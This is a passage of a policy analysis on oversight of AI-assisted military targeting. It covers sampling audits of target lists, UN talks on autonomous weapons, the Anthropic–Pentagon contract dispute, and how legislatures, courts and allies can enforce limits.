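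| Mistakes found among 300 targets | True error rate is probably below (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 per cent |
| 1 | 1.6 per cent |
| 3 | 2.6 per cent |
| 10 | 5.6 per cent |

At two hours a target, the audit takes 600 hours, or a week's work for 15 analysts. A sample of the same size works for a list of 3,000 targets or 30,000, so the audit takes less time per listed target as software produces more of them. It doesn't delay strikes if separate staff carry it out. For a planned campaign, they should do it before the first attack, while the force can still correct any errors they find.

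An audit of 300 of the roughly 1,000 first-day targets in Iran would have had only a 30 per cent chance of including the Minab school. But if 20 of the 1,000 had equally outdated records, the audit would have had a less than one in 1,000 chance of missing them all. The auditors would probably have found that the database was unreliable, which would have been a reason to recheck every entry.

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every mistake they see. If they use the same old database as the first reviewers, they will approve the same school again. If they notice only a quarter of the mistakes, because the rest come from evidence or assumptions that both checks share, a sample with no detected mistakes would show only that the true error rate is below about 4 per cent. Auditors need different sources and a strict definition of a lawful target, and they should separately report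 the cases they can't resolve.

A low average error rate can also hide a much higher rate among some targets. If only 30 of the 300 targets came from a new software function, finding no mistakes among them shows only that the function's error rate is below about 10 per cent. The force should take larger samples from new functions and crowded districts, and repeat the audit when a threshold or the software changes. Even a 1 per cent error rate would mean 130 wrong targets in a campaign of 13,000. The audit can't show whether the expected civilian deaths at a correctly identified target were excessive.

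Commanders may be tempted to cut the checks that produced a good audit result, as the Israeli army reportedly did after sampling Lavender's names. An audit of targets that people had reviewed properly doesn't show what the error rate would be without that review.

### Does oversight help win wars or lose them?

In a January 2026 speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment." In a war against a large army, a force that waits for reviews might lose troops, territory or the war itself, and its own civilians would suffer. An enemy that accepts more mistakes could strike first.

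War on the Rocks argues that oversight gives democracies a strategic advantage, because restraint holds alliances together and keeps voters willing to support a war. In its example, a lawful strike that kills a commander who is secretly discussing a ceasefire could end talks that had taken months to arrange. In British practice, a legal adviser advises on whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser on whether it should.

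The argument about alliances is plausible but hard to test, since governments stay in alliances for many reasons. The commanders who defended the civilian harm programme made a more practical argument. Central Command told Hegseth's staff that the work improved its precision, "making us more lethal." Officials from the Joint Staff and the commands told the inspector general that hitting the wrong target wastes munitions and takes staff away from their normal duties. The missiles that hit the Minab school, for example, did no damage to the missile brigade next door.

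Preventing misidentification therefore helps both the attacker and civilians. The objection is stronger for proportionality, which can require a commander to spare a real military target. But most of the reforms concern misidentification, and how much they slow targeting depends on the kind of target. The table uses the review times assumed above.

| Reform | Extra work for 1,000 planned targets | Delay to an urgent strike |
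|---|---|---|
| Rechecking old records | 250 hours | None for a newly found launcher |
| Automated search for disqualifying facts | 32 hours | Seconds, plus time to read any alert |
| Civilian harm review near homes and schools | 100 hours | A minute or two |
| Logs and named owners | Almost none | None |
| Tests after updates | None on the day | None |
| Sampling audit | 600 hours by separate staff | None |
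| Cap on strikes | Depends on the number of reviewers | None, if urgent threats are exempt |

Without the audit, the first three come to 382 hours, or one shift for 48 people. A government that chooses when to start a war can find that time. Logs, named owners and repeated tests slow targeting so little that fear of losing a war is a poor reason to reject them. The cap is the reform most likely to hurt a force in a long war against an equal opponent, when thousands of new targets may appear in a week and reviewers may be among the casualties. A commander in such a war might reasonably accept shorter reviews for tanks and artillery in open country, while keeping the full review for buildings in towns.

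## Who outside the chain of command can enforce limits?

A defence secretary who adopts these reforms can also drop them, as Pete Hegseth dropped most of the American civilian harm programme. A limit is harder to drop when someone outside the chain of command can enforce it. Other states, suppliers, legislatures, courts and allies have all tried to enforce limits. To succeed, they have to find out what happened, impose consequences for violations and act before the campaign is over.

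### A text without a treaty

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty on weapons that states consider indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia and China, and they have added five protocols on particular dangers, such as incendiary weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Even so, they banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had put them into general use.

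The parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) held 30 days of formal meetings to draft "elements of an instrument", a phrase that left open whether the result would be binding. The group agreed on a non-binding text on 5 September 2026.

The text defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained on the last day that a weapon counts if its users give it a class of targets, such as tanks, and it determines which objects to attack. The definition appears to exclude a weapon that its users send against a particular formation they have identified themselves.

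The hardest argument was over human control. The December 2025 draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that in March the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, delegates quote the phrase in the September text as "control and human judgment".

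With the new word order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", so a government could argue that software may do the controlling as long as a person exercises judgement at some point. Türkiye put on record that the phrase sets no legal standard beyond existing IHL and doesn't require constant direct human control.

Russia, the United States and some other states weakened the text in other ways, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final version omits the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, and any reference to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Losing traceability is especially bad for enforcement, since anyone investigating a strike needs a record of why the weapon selected its target. The chair noted that the text still requires people to be able to understand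 a weapon's anticipated effects. An article on the Lieber Institute's website concludes that the report "does little more than reiterate" existing law.

The CCW's review conference in November had to decide what to do with this text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

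| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

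Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews. They can write much the same draft whether they call the work negotiating or elaborating. The greater loss for treaty supporters is that the parties did not promise prohibitions or a binding result, and any one party can still veto both in 2028.

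### What each side wants

The United States argues that IHL already requires human judgement where it matters, and that no single standard of control suits every weapon. A gun defending a base against drones may need less human input than a loitering munition over a city. A rigid rule could force operators to respond manually to threats that move too fast for them. That is a good objection to requiring approval of every shot, but not to "context-appropriate" control, which would also have varied with the weapon and setting. The remaining dispute is over who decides what the context requires, which the American position leaves to each government. The Lieber Institute article warns that in a long war such flexible standards can "swiftly erode into nominal oversight".

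Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and that states should choose their own forms of control. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. If a weapon hits fewer civilians than a frightened gunner would, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths. But a government that makes this argument should welcome requirements to show that its weapons are predictable and reliable. The experts deleted the wording on predictability and reliability after Russia and others demanded changes.

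China supports a binding treaty only "when conditions are ripe". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, this means after agreement on definitions and scope. The September text goes some way towards agreement on definitions.

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use of all others. An ICRC (2026) working paper proposes that the other weapons be allowed to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, and not, for example, a warehouse that becomes a military objective because someone has stored rockets in it. The ICRC's best argument is that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or where, whereas a bullet follows a predictable path. Critics can answer that a ban on targeting people would also cover a weapon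 that recognised soldiers reliably. But no one has yet shown that a weapon can reliably recognise surrender or injury in combat, so the ban has a strong practical basis for now.

Campaigners count more than 120 states that want binding rules. By September, 76 had said they were ready to negotiate, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Austria argued that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. It also said that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate wouldn't settle the open questions.

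Campaigners add that delay favours the armies already building the weapons. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The ban on blinding lasers supports the campaigners' argument, because states gave up a weapon that few of their soldiers relied on. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) warns that treating anything short of a ban as failure can hide how much states already agree on.

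Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single state has a veto, backed a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument. Canada and its partners negotiated a ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW after talks there disappointed them, and more than 160 states eventually joined the resulting 1997 treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five NATO members that border Russia began to withdraw.

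A treaty on autonomy would also be harder to police than one on mines. Inspectors can count mines, but two drones that look identical may run different software, and a crew can switch some air defence systems to automatic fire in moments. A treaty could still give national courts a clear rule to apply and suppliers a reason to refuse an order. Proving violations would require the traceability that the experts removed.

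### The systems the talks leave out

A treaty on autonomous weapons would have changed little at Minab or in Gaza, because Maven and Lavender are not autonomous weapons. They propose targets, and people order the strikes. A strict treaty might even encourage a force to add an officer who approves each strike in a few seconds, since that would take the weapon outside the rules. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) suggests that states may be missing a chance to connect the autonomous weapons talks with the wider discussion of military AI.

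That wider discussion is at an earlier stage. UN members met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for an "informal exchange" on AI in targeting and military decisions. The United States did not attend, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

In its briefing for the meeting, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states had, among other things, made sure that the speed and scale of these systems stayed within what their users can follow. It would have stopped officers from adopting Lavender's lists without examining them. But the proposal is very broad, and armed forces that have built their targeting around such software are unlikely to accept it. States should at least exempt software used to find reasons to cancel a strike.

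Laurent Gisel, who leads the ICRC's legal work on warfare, favors specific limits on decision-support systems that take people out of the decision to attack. *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) quotes his warning that targets "are created at higher speed and higher frequency" and then attacked sooner.

Voluntary declarations cover decision support. The main ones come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the 2024 blueprint in Seoul, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed the document meant to put such ideas into practice, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Human Rights Watch objects that vague talk of "responsibility" can obscure states' existing legal duties.

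The existing declarations provide for no inspections or penalties. A declaration can still be useful because governments can adopt one in months and it can cover any kind of software. If it committed them to publish how often audits find wrong targets, outsiders would have figures to check.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can impose a limit much faster than a treaty conference can, by writing it into a contract. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon, seeking assurances that the military would not use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use the models in any way it considered lawful, according to ABC News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

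When Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation exists to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal judge ruled that the administration had illegally retaliated against the company, the Financial Express reported. OpenAI had meanwhile reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. That agreement referred to the department's existing policy on human control.

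Trump's June memorandum on military AI addressed a related fear, that a supplier might switch off software during an operation. Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, reports that the memorandum bars companies from disabling deployed models without approval.

The Pentagon has a serious argument against limits set by suppliers. Voters can remove a government, and Congress can change its policies, but neither can remove a company's chief executive. If five suppliers each attach their own conditions, a commander may not know which functions will work in an emergency. The next executive's conditions may also be worse than Anthropic's. A private citizen has already decided, rightly or wrongly, whether an army could carry out an operation. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack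 on Russian warships.

The first argument for Anthropic is that a contract needs two willing parties. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and a manufacturer that knows its product's faults should be free not to sell it for a dangerous use. "Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the Pentagon's own lawyers first decide what is lawful, and courts seldom review their decisions.

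The two sides' arguments apply at different times. Before signing, a company should be able to refuse a use, and the government should be able to buy elsewhere without punishing it for refusing. Once troops depend on the software, the government has good reason to forbid a sudden shutdown. But the memorandum's rule becomes dangerous if engineers find a fault that is sending missiles at the wrong buildings and must wait for permission to disable the function. The contract could require the engineers to warn the commander immediately and let the commander switch the function off within minutes.

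Suppliers often can't see whether a customer keeps to the terms. In August 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft, which had not found this itself, said its own review did not look at the customer's content. Seven weeks after the report, it cut off some of the unit's services.

How much a supplier's refusal hinders the military also depends on whether rivals will take its place. Palantir took over Project Maven when Google left, and other companies' models have replaced Claude. Replacing Claude still took the Pentagon from February until about October, so one refusal can cause real inconvenience. The limit would be much stronger if all the leading developers insisted on the same term, but that would also give a few companies more power over national defence than many voters would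 want.

### Legislatures

A legislature can stop a bombing campaign by refusing to pay for it. American aircraft began bombing Cambodia in March 1969, and the Nixon administration hid the raids from most of Congress. Once members knew, they needed several attempts and a compromise with the president to cut off funding as of 15 August 1973. The bombing ended that day, more than four years after it began.

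Secrecy remains the main obstacle to congressional oversight. A committee can't easily check a commander's account, such as Admiral Brad Cooper's statement to senators in May that he knew of only one incident of civilian casualties in Iran. Congress learns more when it sends people to investigate inside the military, as the inspector general's report on the civilian harm programme and the Government Accountability Office's survey of AI projects show. Neither report examined a particular strike.

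Smaller funding conditions can force the release of information. In December 2025 Congress withheld a quarter of the travel budget for Hegseth's office until the Pentagon handed over unedited videos of strikes on suspected drug boats. Members could similarly make funds conditional on the release of the unpublished Minab report. The lost travel money is minor for a department of that size, but a defense secretary may prefer releasing a document to defending the decision to withhold it every week.

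Reporting deadlines are often too long for this kind of war. At the average pace of strikes in Iran, American forces would hit about 10,000 targets in the 30 days that the Pentagon has to tell Congress about a change to its autonomous weapons directive. Lawmakers could instead require notice before a change takes effect, or make funding for targeting software depend on an audit completed in peacetime. Either rule would work only if a majority were willing to enforce it against a president, who would often be from its own party.

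### Courts

American judges have mostly refused to review air strikes. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a case brought by relatives of two Yemenis killed in a 2012 drone strike, holding that such decisions belong to the elected branches. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required dismissal, but asked, "if judges will not check this outsized power, then who will?" The families never got a ruling on whether the strike was lawful, whereas Anthropic, which had lost government business, got a ruling about six months after its designation.

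Israel's Supreme Court went further. It ruled in 2006 that the army must verify carefully before it kills a suspected militant, and must investigate independently afterwards. The case took almost five years. The rule is clear enough to apply to Lavender, because checking for a male voice is not careful verification. But a court can't enforce a rule against a practice it doesn't know about, and +972 did not publish its account of Lavender until six months into the war.

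Judges can also act against a state that supplies the attacker. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the Netherlands to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel because of a clear risk that Israel would use the aircraft in serious violations of IHL. The Dutch Supreme Court later ruled that the government itself must reassess the licence, and kept the exports suspended in the meantime. The first order came 128 days after the war in Gaza began, which is quick for a court but slow compared with an air campaign like the one in Iran. Israel could also get parts from other countries.

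International inquiries also struggle with time and access. The UN mission on Iran published its findings on Minab more than six months after the strike and had no power to make the United States hand over its files.

### Allies

An ally can act before a strike by withholding bases, airspace or intelligence that the attacker needs. In 1986 France and Spain refused to let American bombers based in Britain cross their territory to attack Libya, so the bombers flew a much longer route round Spain. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament rejected a plan for American troops to invade Iraq from Turkish soil, so the invasion force had to attack from the south. The refusals made both operations harder but did not stop them.

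Intelligence partners know more about targeting than most outsiders because they know what information they supplied and sometimes have officers in the headquarters that uses it. They also have a legal reason to be careful, since a state that knowingly helps another break international law can share responsibility. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence with the United States about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered the American strikes illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false and said nothing had hindered the operation, and the strikes continued.

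A smaller ally may be unwilling to risk a quarrel with the country that protects it, and withholding intelligence can leave the attacker knowing less about a target. A blanket refusal is therefore a poor choice when the ally holds the newest photographs of a site. The ally would do better to unconditionally share evidence that a building is civilian and restrict only information that helps find targets. For example, Britain could agree to help locate a building only if the American file showed that someone had checked its use in the past month. Officials could settle that condition in peacetime, and a liaison officer could apply it in minutes. It would not affect targets that American forces could find without British help.
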